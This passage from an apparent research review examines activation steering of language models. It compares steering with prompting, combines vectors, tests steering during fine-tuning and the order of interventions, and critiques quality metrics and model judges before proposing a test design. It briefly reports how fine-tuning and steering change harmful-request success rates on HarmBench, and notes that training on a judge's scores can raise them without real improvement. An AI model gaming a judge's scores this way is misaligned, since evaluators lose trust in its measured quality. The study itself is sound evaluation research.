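| Steered at −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 13.7 |
| Prompted against the trait | 0.13 | −0.30 | 15.2 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 | 12.6 |
| Prompted toward the trait | 0.16 | 0.27 | 10.4 |
| Steered at 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 10.2 |
| Steered at 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 11.1 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering controls small models more strongly than prompting does. For topic and sentiment, this held at a strength of 2, where quality dropped. At a strength of 1, steering and prompting were about equal, and prompting was better at making the text more complex. On larger models, the two methods performed similarly overall. Prompting had a negligible effect on quality, so it is the safer choice if it produces enough of the trait. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) similarly describes prompting as competitive with common steering methods when text quality is also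 considered.

Braun and colleagues needed less steering for the same effect when they combined a vector with a matching prompt. On Gemma 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift.

They call this advantage synergistic, but the two effects may just add up. The combined runs used a neutral prompt at strength zero and an encouraging one at 0.5, so the change over that first step includes the prompt's own effect. On Llama 1B, the prompt alone raised sentiment by 0.35. In another of their comparisons, a vector at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment by less than 0.25. Together, these give up to 0.6, which is more than enough to explain the shift on Gemma, though this is only a rough check because the figures come from different models.

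At the same steering strength, the combination lowered quality more than the vector alone, especially at strengths above 1. The combination's advantage is that it allows a lower strength, but how much quality this preserves depends on the trait. For readability, the judge's fluency scores were 0.99 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.69 at 1.5, so a lower strength could help a lot. For sentiment on Llama 8B, similarity to the reference summaries was stable up to 1.5, so a lower strength would help less. For toxicity, the combination produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths, but quality was unacceptable from 1.5 upward.

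Braun and colleagues conclude that combining steering with prompting offers the best balance of control and quality. The evidence supports this conclusion well when the combination is compared with steering alone. The combination is a better choice than prompting alone only for someone who wants more of the trait than a prompt can produce.

How a prompt and a vector combine also depends on the model. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to match models' values to survey results from particular countries. On average, using both methods brought all three tested models closer to the survey results than either method alone. On Gemma, the prompt mostly strengthened the vector's effect, while on Qwen it also changed the direction the values moved. Llama's values barely moved. These results measure the target trait, not whether the answers got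 better or worse.

### Plain instructions also get harder to combine

When an answer must meet several demands at once, some failures come from the demands themselves. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving models ordinary written instructions to answer in a given language, length, letter case or number of sentences. A program checked whether each answer met every demand.

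The table shows the success rates for written instructions alone. Radevski and colleagues trained their own method on 11 of the 15 behaviours and held out the other four, including German and title case. This split did not affect the written instructions, which involved no training, but the held-out behaviours happened to be harder.

| Demands | Qwen3 8B, main set | Llama 3 8B, main set | Qwen3 8B, with held-out | Llama 3 8B, with held-out |
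|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| 2 | 90.7% | 88.1% | 71.8% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 79.4% | 54.0% | 40.2% |

In the main set, the success rate falls about as much as it would if each demand failed independently. If Qwen meets any one demand 94.8% of the time, it should meet three together 0.948³ = 85.2% of the time, close to the observed 83.7%. The same calculation for Llama gives 80.4%, against an observed 79.4%. More demands create more chances to fail, so a falling success rate is not by itself evidence that the instructions interfere with one another.

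The harder combinations, each of which included at least one held-out behaviour, show signs of conflict between demands. If failures were independent, Llama would succeed about 54% of the time even if all three demands were held-out behaviours, but it succeeded only 40.2% of the time. Some demands also conflict directly. Radevski and colleagues note that title case fits poorly with German, which has its own rule of capitalising every noun.

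The writing styles that Subbiah and colleagues combined faded as they added vectors, and some of that fading might also have occurred with a prompt that asked for the same styles. But the difficulty of meeting several demands at once can't explain everything that happens to steered answers. When Radevski and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to give Qwen3 8B two of the main demands, it met both only 1.6% of the time, compared with 90.7% with instructions, and the steered text was broken. This is an unusually hard test of steering vectors, because they are poorly suited to controlling exact word counts and letter case.

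The written instructions didn't seem to reduce quality. A model judge gave the answers 4.9 out of 5 whether there were two demands or three. However, the judge scored only answers that met every demand, so it would have missed any damage to the others.

Radevski and colleagues propose steering tokens, which resemble both prompts and vectors. For each behaviour, they train a vector that sits in the input like an extra word, so that the model responds as it would to the written instruction. They train another vector to join behaviours, as the word "and" would. This is not activation steering in the usual sense, because it does not directly edit the activations inside the model. Combining the tokens with written instructions generally worked best. On Llama 3 8B, doing so raised the success rate for the hardest three-behaviour combinations from 40.2% to 52.9%, which again suggests that a prompt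 and a learned vector can complement each other.

### Steering after training and during it

Fine-tuning can give a model an unwanted trait along with the skill it was meant to teach. In the persona vector tests described earlier, researchers subtracted a vector after fine-tuning to remove such traits, which could lower MMLU accuracy. Anthropic also tested "preventative steering", in which researchers add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it before using the model. Because the vector already supplies the trait that the training data would otherwise teach, there is less pressure during fine-tuning to build the trait into the model's weights.

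A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose the training data favour a shift of 3 along the direction for hallucination.

| Procedure | Shift learned in the weights | Shift from the vector in use | Total in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Steering by −3 after training | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Steering by +3 during training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering by +2 during training | 1 | 0 | 1 |

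Steering by −3 after training and steering by +3 during training give the same total in this example. But in a real model, the learned shift varies between prompts. If the shift is only +1 on an exam question, a fixed vector of −3 pushes the activation to −2, which may be outside the range that later layers handle well. Preventative steering doesn't cause this overshoot because it applies no vector after training.

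A follow-up experiment tested both approaches on a model learning new facts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each written as 20 different question-answer pairs. They expected this to increase hallucination because a new fact, like an invented one, is a statement that the model's earlier training gave little support for.

| Condition | Steering strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
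|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Steered after training | 2.0 | 37% |
| Steered during training | 1.25 | 79% |

The researchers chose the two steering strengths so that each brought hallucination down to its level before fine-tuning, which makes the accuracy losses comparable. Steering after fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 56 points and steering during it lowered accuracy by 14, so 42 points of the larger loss were avoidable. The other 14 could come partly from suppressing hallucination itself, since a model that is less willing to make uncertain claims may also withhold facts it has only just learned.

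Steering after training also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while steering during training largely preserved it. On medical training data that didn't encourage hallucination or sycophancy, preventative steering pushed both traits below their usual level, almost to zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. The model seems to have learned a negative shift to offset the unnecessary steering vector.

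### How well preventative steering preserves ability

Anthropic reports that preventative steering caused "little-to-no degradation" in MMLU scores. A critic has published an objection citing a graph for the trait "evil". As the critic reads it, steering at a strength of 1.0 during training lowered the trait score from about 90% to 50% and MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 50%. A loss of that size would contradict "little-to-no" for that setting, but it would still fit Anthropic's more modest claim that steering during training preserves ability better than steering afterwards. The figures are approximate and cover only this trait.

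Later evidence on two other traits is more favourable. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3 during training. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths for any model and trait, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly.

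The models also kept much of the unwanted traits. Fine-tuning had raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength, hallucination scores were still between 70% and 95%, and sycophancy scores were between 28% and 76%. Accuracy may therefore have held up partly because steering suppressed the traits only weakly. The experiment on new facts reduced hallucination much more, possibly because it steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one.

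Steering after training could not be included in a trait-matched comparison because it was applied to the original models, which had much lower trait scores to begin with. Coherence on those models stayed above 89% except when Llama 3.1 8B was steered against hallucination at a strength of 3, which reduced it to 40%.

Preventative steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests, a change that did not show up in MMLU or coherence scores. On HarmBench, which measures how often harmful requests succeed, steering Qwen2.5-7B with the hallucination vector at a strength of 3 lowered the success rate from 72.3% to 4.4%. Steering may mostly have prevented damage from the fine-tuning data, since without steering, the model trained on hallucination data complied far more often than the one trained on sycophancy data, which complied 20% of the time.

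The effects of the sycophancy vector were smaller and less consistent. On Llama, harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded more often (11.9% against 8.2%), but compliance with unsafe requests from the XSTest benchmark fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be noise. The drop on HarmBench with the hallucination vector is much less likely to be noise, because it was at least 39 points on all three models.

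### When the order of interventions matters

In the experiment on new facts, the same kind of vector gave very different results when used before and after the weights had changed. Earlier research had found that order also matters for other changes to a model. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of intervention, none of them activation steering, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Knowledge editing changes particular facts, unlearning removes unwanted knowledge, and compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, either by deleting weights (pruning) or by storing them less precisely (quantisation).

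They applied each pair in both orders and measured the difference:

**order sensitivity = |score(A then B) − score(B then A)|**

Scores range from 0 to 1, and a sensitivity of 0 means that order made no difference. The table shows the sensitivity for several pairs, measured by whether the edited facts remained and by MMLU.

| Editing method | Other intervention | Edited facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
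| MEMIT | Pruning with Wanda | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning | Quantisation with AWQ | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT | Unlearning with gradient difference | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| LoRA | Unlearning with gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the edits succeeded completely in one order and failed completely in the other. MMLU accuracy differed by only 7 points, partly because this unlearning method lowered it to 36% or less in both orders. The combination of MEMIT and Wanda is more informative about ordinary use. MMLU accuracy was the same in both orders, but edit success differed by 24 points.

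Kolbeinsson and colleagues found no order that was best for every pair of methods. When they compressed models by quantisation, compressing before editing worked better with AWQ, but editing first worked better with GPTQ. They generally recommended unlearning before compression.

Later work has found some patterns, but they depend on the method. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) concludes that when someone both prunes and quantises a model, the stronger compression should come last. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearning worked better after quantisation than before it, contrary to the earlier recommendation, but the difference was tiny. With 8-bit quantisation, the main unlearning score was 0.764 in one order and 0.762 in the other, and MMLU accuracy was 57.3% and 57.1%.

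Whether order matters depends on which methods are combined. Adding two fixed vectors at the same layer gives the same activation in either order. But fine-tuning or compressing a model after building a vector can change the activations that the vector was built from, so a steering strength that was harmless on the original model may be too high or too low on the new one.

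## What quality metrics and model judges detect and miss

Researchers measure the quality of steered answers in six main ways. Each can detect real damage but misses some answers that a user would consider worse. Combining the measures into one score creates further problems, as does relying on a language model as the judge.

| Measure | Damage it catches | Damage it passes over |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Garbled or improbable wording | Repetition, factual errors, changes of subject |
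| Judged coherence | Garbled text, repetition | Factual errors, missing advice |
| Judged relevance | Answers on the wrong subject | Evasive or wrong answers on the right subject |
| Task accuracy | Lost knowledge, faulty reasoning | Missing explanations, awkward prose |
| Instruction-following tests | Ignored lengths and formats | Poor content in the right format |
| Pairwise preference | Any difference the judge notices | Errors the judge doesn't recognise, the size of the loss |

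### Perplexity and judged scores

To calculate perplexity, an evaluator runs the answer through a language model and records the probability p that the model gives to each of the N tokens:

**perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)**

Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can get a low perplexity and pass as fluent. Suppose an answer starts with ten tokens at a probability of 0.25 each, which gives a perplexity of 4, then repeats itself for thirty more at 0.95. Its perplexity falls to about 1.5, although the answer has become useless. A limit on perplexity therefore needs a separate limit on repetition, which Ong and colleagues included when they chose their steering strengths.

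Perplexity can also rise for harmless reasons. Pirate vocabulary, for example, is improbable whether a steering vector or a prompt produces it. Adarsh and colleagues compared perplexity with changes in how steered text presents arguments and explanations, and found that many real changes barely affect perplexity.

A model judge can recognise repetition directly, but its instructions determine what else it counts as a fault. Yang and colleagues took their judge prompts from the steering benchmark AxBench. The fluency judge receives only the answer, and its prompt instructs it to ignore completeness, relevance and informativeness. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) also instructs its judge not to mark down answers that stop mid-sentence, because the experiment limits their length. This avoids penalising good answers that exceed the limit, but it also means the judge won't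 mark down an answer for being cut off when steering has made it too long-winded to finish.

The AxBench relevance judge scores only whether the answer and the request share a topic. If a user asks whether a train runs on Sundays, a paragraph about the history of Sunday trains could get full marks without answering the question. Kang and colleagues instead used a single score for both relevance and coherence. A zero could mean either a fluent answer to a different question or a string of nonsense, which indicate different problems with the steering.

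### Exams, instructions and preferences

Task accuracy is the hardest of these measures to dispute, because the right answer doesn't depend on a judge. But it can barely move while steering alters the model's output considerably. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a 1.5-billion-parameter model to rely more on text supplied with a question. At a strength of 20, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on MMLU and from 75.4% to 75.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Neither change was significant.

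Meanwhile, the model's next-token probabilities moved steadily away from the unsteered ones. The paper measures this with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.019 at a strength of 10, 0.076 at 20 and 0.303 at 40. KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is for the worse, and random vectors of the same length produced more than half as much divergence. But it does show that the model's behavior can change while its exam score stays level.

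The MMLU result is also weak evidence that accuracy was preserved. The measured drop on 1,000 questions was 2.3 points, or about one standard error according to the paper, so a true loss of 6 points would also fit the data.

Yang and colleagues used only the easiest of MATH's five levels, so their results can't show whether steering disrupts longer chains of reasoning. They also found that some weak interventions raised the 2B model's MMLU accuracy, but the gains disappeared or became losses when they steered in the opposite direction. An average over many traits can therefore look stable because improvements from some vectors cancel out damage from others.

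IFEval's strict score counts a prompt as a success only if the answer meets every instruction in it. This catches a steered model that ignores a word limit, but three bullet points of nonsense still satisfy a request for three bullet points. The score can also penalise the intended trait, since a model made concise by either steering or prompting may fail a request for at least 400 words.

In a pairwise test, a judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. This test comes closest to measuring perceived helpfulness, because the judge can take anything it notices into account. But the win rate doesn't measure how much better the chosen answers are. If steering slightly improves 60 answers out of 100 and ruins the other 40, the steered model wins 60% of the comparisons.

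No single measure of side effects can replace the others. When Yang and colleagues ranked steering methods separately by each side effect, the rankings agreed fairly well on the 9B model but less consistently on the 2B model. They suggest that the small model already failed many of the harder questions, so steering could not lower its scores much further. On both models, however, the rate of needless refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other measures, so a method that barely affects performance in mathematics may still make the model refuse more harmless requests.

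### The harmonic-mean score

AxBench combines three ratings from 0 to 2 into one score for each answer:

**score = 3 / (1/trait + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)**

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a strong trait can't make up for unreadable text.

| Answer | Trait | Relevance | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered, a little awkward | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Steered, awkward and barely relevant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
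| Steered, unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsteered, flawless | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The combined score is a reasonable way to look for a steering strength that produces the trait without ruining the text. But it can't measure how well steering preserves quality, because a flawless unsteered answer without the trait scores zero. If steering adds the trait but makes that answer awkward and barely relevant, the relevance and fluency scores both halve while the combined score rises from 0 to 1.2.

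Different failures can also look alike in the combined score. Yang and colleagues calculated how much of each method's improvement in this score remained when they switched from English to four other languages. On the 2B model, FLAS, which steers with a separate trained network, kept 43% of its improvement, and difference-of-means steering kept 46%. The table shows the change in each rating in English, then the average change across the other languages.

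| Method | Trait gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

FLAS mainly lost the trait, while difference-of-means steering kept it but lost much more quality. The similar figures of 43% and 46% don't show this difference.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) reduces this problem by scoring quality as the harmonic mean of each reply's relevance and fluency and reporting the trait separately. The flawless unsteered answer gets the maximum of 2, and any damage lowers the score. An evaluator still needs the two individual ratings to see which one fell.

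### Why the order of averaging matters

Suppose a test has only two answers. One is fluent and relevant but lacks the trait, and the other shows the trait but is off topic and unreadable.

| | Trait | Relevance | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of each rating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the evaluator takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages across answers, the result is 0. If the evaluator averages each rating across answers first and then takes the harmonic mean, the result is 1, although neither answer succeeds. Averaging first never lowers the final score.

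Yang and colleagues combine the ratings into a score for each answer and then average the scores, as does *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) first averages each rating over a concept's test instructions and then combines the averages. Scores from the two methods are not comparable, even when the judge prompts and the formula are the same.

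Kang and colleagues also averaged each measure across answers before combining them, which matters more here because they were testing whether two traits appear together. Suppose half the answers are in German but as long as before, the other half are in English but 80% shorter, and all are relevant. The averages are 0.5 for language, 0.4 for brevity and 1 for relevance, which gives a score of 0.55 even though no answer is both short and in German. Nothing suggests their real results were this extreme, but the score alone can't show how often both traits appeared in the same answer.

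### Choosing a strength by the score it will report

Many studies choose the steering strength based on quality, as Subbiah and colleagues did with their coherence limit of 75. This is a reasonable way to find a usable setting, but the coherence score at that setting then reflects the limit more than the steering method. A vector that ruins text at a strength of 2 and one that works well up to 10 can both end up with a coherence of 76, because the search raises each vector's strength until coherence nears the limit. Comparing how much of the trait each vector produces at its chosen strength is more informative.

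Reporting coherence from the same answers used to choose the steering strength adds a second error. Suppose the true average at some strength is 73, just below the minimum of 75, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20. An average of five answers has a standard error of about 9, so it will reach 75 by chance about 41% of the time. When it does, it will typically be around 81, which overstates coherence by 8 points at a strength that should have failed.

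Testing the chosen strength on new prompts removes this second error. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* uses five instructions per concept to choose the strength and the rest to evaluate it. Yang and colleagues chose strengths on the full evaluation set and acknowledge that this may make their results somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because they picked one strength per method for hundreds of concepts, and random variation mostly averages out over that many answers.

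*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* reports each concept's highest combined score across all steering strengths. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. It is also closer to what steering could achieve with perfect tuning for each concept than to what a user would get from one fixed setting.

The limit largely determines the coherence score even on fresh prompts. To measure how much steering harms answer quality, an evaluator needs either a metric that wasn't used to choose the steering strength or results for the whole range of strengths.

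The same circularity can affect judges. Training a system on a judge's scores may raise those scores without any real improvement. *Steerable by Design* describes an attacker trained to remove the target concept from a model's replies. A small local judge supplied the training rewards, while a different model, gpt-5.6-luna, produced every reported score. This is better than using one judge for both, but the small judge was trained on the larger one's ratings, so the two may share some mistakes.

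### Errors that model judges make

A model judge may score the intended trait as damage. Xenos and colleagues left concepts such as punctuation marks out of their human study because text successfully steered toward them looks the same as broken text. Less extreme traits can cause the same problem. The AxBench fluency prompt lists repetitive structures as a fault, so a model steered to write with refrains could lose points for doing it well. Izawa and colleagues' coherence score had this problem with the hallucinating persona.

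An evaluator can check whether the trait itself lowers scores by having the judge score well-written, unsteered text that shows the trait. If good human-written pirate dialogue gets 1 out of 2 for fluency, then a score of 1 for a model steered to talk like a pirate is not evidence that steering damaged its fluency. The comparison text can also come from a model prompted to show the trait.

Model judges also often prefer longer answers, so AlpacaEval includes a win rate that adjusts for length. A judge with this preference would exaggerate the harm from steering toward conciseness and understate the harm from a vector that makes the model ramble. Herbster and colleagues found that very strong uniform steering nearly tripled the length of replies, so such a judge could overrate bad settings.

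However, length may not be the main influence on a judge's scores. It explained little of the variation in Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix. Comparing steered and unsteered answers of similar length is a simple check, but it would also remove real differences if steering lowers quality by shortening the answers.

A third possible error is that a judge scores text from its own model family too highly. Kang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to score answers that included some from Qwen2.5 models, and Diallo and colleagues had a model rate texts it had written itself. Neither arrangement proves that the scores were biased. If a judge adds five points to anything from its own family, the bonus cancels out when an evaluator compares steered and unsteered answers from the same model, but not when the evaluator compares a Qwen model with a Llama model.

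The bias could also take a form that doesn't cancel out. If a judge scores text higher for resembling what it would have written itself, steering may reduce that resemblance and so lower the score for reasons unrelated to quality. These studies don't test whether this happens.

In AxBench, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with people's scores, almost the same as the 0.57 between people. But that check involved five people and one model, so it can't rule out a bias that affects only certain traits.

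### Reducing judge errors

The evaluator should not tell the judge which answer was steered or how strongly, to keep an assumption of damage from lowering the score. This works less well when the trait is obvious, because a judge comparing a joyful answer with a neutral one can easily identify which was steered. Including answers prompted to show the same trait also helps, because a joyful answer may then be prompted rather than steered.

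Rating each quality in a separate call keeps the judge's score on one from influencing its score on another. AxBench does this, and Xenos and colleagues also collected their human ratings separately for each quality.

However, separate calls can make trait penalties harder to deal with. If a fluency judge's prompt doesn't say that the model was meant to talk like a pirate, the judge may mark the dialect as bad grammar. Including that information avoids this mistake, but the judge may then miss real errors by treating them as part of the dialect. Neither prompt is clearly better, so both are worth testing on a sample that people have also rated.

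If judges from two model families measure the same loss in quality, a bias toward one family is unlikely to explain it. But both judges may score long answers too high or answers in pirate speak too low, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors that most language models share.

### How a total can hide a side effect

Even accurate scores can mislead when aggregated. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues compared the effects of steering against social bias on pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The aggregate metrics hid this difference. The researchers define "intervention fidelity" as the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended. They hypothesize that fine-tuning leaves the activations for different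 behaviours more entangled, which makes steering less precise.

Suppose, for example, that out of 100 answers, 50 follow a stereotype, 30 go against it and 20 are unrelated. Steering then makes ten of the unrelated answers go against the stereotype. The stereotyped share of relevant answers falls from 50/80 (62.5%) to 50/90 (55.6%), so bias seems to have fallen even though the model still gives 50 stereotyped answers.

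Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found a related problem in BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions come with too little information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is a product:

**ambiguous bias score = answer rate × (2s − 1)**

Here the answer rate is how often the model chooses something other than "unknown", and s is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. A model that answers less often gets a score closer to zero even if s stays the same.

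When a difference-of-means direction for stereotypes was removed from Qwen2.5-7B, its bias score on questions about religion fell slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, while its answer rate fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing each score by its answer rate gives 0.089 before steering and 0.148 after, so the answers the model still gave were more biased than before. Part of this rise may be due to a change in which questions it answered.

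The ambiguous score fell in all 11 of BBQ's categories. In the other half of the questions, the context gives the answer, and BBQ's bias score leaves out "unknown" responses. That score fell in only eight categories. In four of those eight, it was already below zero and moved further from it, so the model became slightly more biased against the stereotypes. Only four of the 11 categories moved closer to no bias.

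Choosing "unknown" more often is an improvement only when the context doesn't settle the question. In six categories where Li and colleagues checked individual questions, steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of the ambiguous questions and 20.8% of those that the context does answer. Because the two rates are so close, steering seems to have made the model more likely to choose "unknown" in general, rather than better at detecting missing information.

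This problem doesn't occur on every model. On Llama 3.2 3B, the answer rate hardly changed, and bias scores fell in all six tested categories for questions that the context answers. The bias score on ambiguous questions didn't improve in any of the six, so on its own it would have been misleading here too.

### What researchers asked for in 2024

Several of these problems were known before most current benchmarks existed. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluations of steering relied too much on hand-picked demonstrations. They called for tests that resemble real uses, consider the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, allow standardised comparisons between behaviours, and include meaningful baselines. When they applied these standards, contrastive activation addition worked less well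 than earlier papers had reported.

Around the same time, other steering researchers recommended that every paper report losses in general performance, which many papers left out or underestimated. They suggested measuring these losses with small versions of popular benchmarks and the steered model's perplexity on high-quality human-written text. They also called for tests on open-ended questions, longer conversations and agentic tasks, and for published examples of failure.

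The field has since adopted much of this advice. *SteeringControl* (2025), an earlier version of the *SteeringSafety* benchmark, measures side effects as well as the intended change. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should preserve: general abilities, related safeguards, and those safeguards under attack. Fluency scores and exams cover only the first. Prompting is now a common baseline, and many groups use the AxBench ratings on open-ended requests, although they average them differently.

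Most of these tests still cover only side effects that someone thought to list. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) addresses this by comparing longer answers from the original and altered models on aligned prompts, so that differences in context aren't mistaken for effects of the intervention. It also criticises tests that reduce a behaviour to a single yes or no. It limits false alarms by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are due to chance. A person still has to decide whether a confirmed difference makes the answers worse.

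Researchers have been slower to test long conversations. Xenos et al. and Herbster et al. found that repetition grew over ten or more turns. A test of single replies would have missed this with any quality metric.

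## How to test quality when interventions are combined

Suppose a company wants its customer-support assistant to be warmer and more concise, and has built a steering vector for each trait. Before using both, it needs to know how much the two together lower answer quality, and whether that loss exceeds the sum of the losses each causes alone. Most steps in the test proposed here come from published work, but none of the combined-steering studies covered so far used all of them.

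The closest template is *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which measured how much answer quality drops when engineers make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely or skipping some of its layers. Kaplan ran every version on the same 220 prompts, set the largest acceptable loss in advance, and included versions with known results to check the test itself. The paper recommends the method for any change meant to preserve quality, but doesn't try it on steering.

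### Conditions and comparisons

The model answers every test prompt under each condition in the table. The scores are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Score | What the comparison with unsteered answers isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90 | – |
| Unsteered, second run | 90 | Noise, or a fault in the setup |
| Warmth vector | 87 | The loss from the warmth vector alone |
| Concision vector | 84 | The loss from the concision vector alone |
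| Both vectors | 78 | The whole loss that users would experience |
| Random vectors of the same total length | 89 | The loss from a shift of that size in any direction |
| Prompt asking for both traits | 82 | The loss from being warm and concise |
| Both vectors, much too strong | 55 | Whether the test can detect serious damage |

Using both vectors together lowered the quality score by 12 points. The company can split this loss in two ways, depending on what it wants to decide. The separate losses of 3 and 6 points add up to 9, so the interaction is −3. Testing the vectors one at a time would have missed that quarter of the loss. The prompted answers lost 8 points, so if they are as warm and as concise as the steered ones, only 4 of the 12 points are damage from steering.

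Most of these conditions have precedents. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) steers models to resist unsupported objections and to change their answer when they should, first separately and then jointly. Kang and colleagues compared combined vectors with a prompt that asked for both traits. A company making the same comparison should write several prompts of different intensity and pick one whose answers match the steered answers on both warmth and concision.

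The evaluator should draw random pairs of vectors with the same lengths and the same angle between them as the real pair, so that the total shift is the same size. For example, if the warmth vector shifts the activation by 3, the concision vector shifts it by 4, and their cosine similarity is 0.2, the total shift is about 5.5. Two independently drawn random vectors of those lengths would give a total of only about 5, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. The evaluator should also test several random pairs, because a single random direction may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless.

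Yang and colleagues used a different control for single vectors, shuffling the labels on their training examples before taking the difference of means. The resulting vector probably lies closer than a purely random one to the directions in which ordinary activations vary, so it may be a stricter control, provided the evaluator scales it to the same length.

The second unsteered run takes little compute and can reveal a surprising amount of noise. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B twice on 27 hard mathematics problems, it solved 19 the first time and 15 the second. With only one run of each condition, an evaluator could easily have mistaken a drop of that size for damage. Kaplan also tested a version that should have matched the original model exactly, which exposed two programming errors during development. The equivalent for steering is to run the steering code with α set to 0.

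The opposite mistake is to conclude that steering is harmless because steered and unsteered answers get the same scores, when the metric may be unable to detect damage. Including deliberately oversteered versions in the test guards against this. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of drug trials, similarly points out that when a new drug does as well as an old one, both may be equally ineffective, and only a placebo group would reveal it. Kaplan included two oversteered versions that had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale in earlier tests. They lost 1.07 and 1.67 this time, so the test detected the damage, although the earlier results predicted its size poorly.

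### Separate prompts for tuning

Every condition needs the same test prompts because prompts differ widely in difficulty. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 25 in each condition, and scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.68 between any two conditions. The difference between two conditions on the same prompt then has a standard deviation of 20. If each condition used different prompts, the evaluator would need about three times as many per condition for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for this reason.

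The other settings should match too, including the token limit and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

The company should choose its steering strengths on prompts that it doesn't use in the final test, and build the vectors from a third set. This is more important when tuning two vectors at once, because there are more settings that could look good by luck. Suppose the company uses 20 prompts to test five strengths of each vector, for a total of 25 combinations. Each combination's average score would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. If all 25 were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring combination would still appear about 9 points better than it was.

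### Varying the strength of the combination

Steering strengths that work well separately may be too high together. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that adding several vectors at different layers can make a model's activations even less stable than a single vector does. An evaluator who tests two vectors together only at the strengths tuned for each alone can't tell whether the traits conflict or the total shift is too large.

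The simplest solution is to test each vector at zero, half and full strength, in every combination. The table extends the invented scores.

| | No concision | Half concision | Full concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warmth | 90 | 89 | 84 |
| Half warmth | 89 | 88 | 82 |
| Full warmth | 87 | 86 | 78 |

At half strength, the pair scores what adding the separate losses predicts, so the interaction is zero (88 − 89 − 89 + 90 = 0). The interaction of −3 appears only at full strength. A test at one strength would therefore have supported either the conclusion that the vectors' losses add or the conclusion that the vectors interact, depending on the strength chosen.

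The company also needs trait scores for each cell. If half-strength answers are noticeably warmer and shorter than unsteered ones, losing 2 points may be acceptable. If they aren't, the small loss only shows that weak steering does little.

### What the test prompts should cover

Customer questions should make up much of the test, because that is where users will experience the steering. The test also needs tasks unrelated to warmth or concision, such as translating a paragraph or fixing a bug, since a vector that is always active will affect these too.

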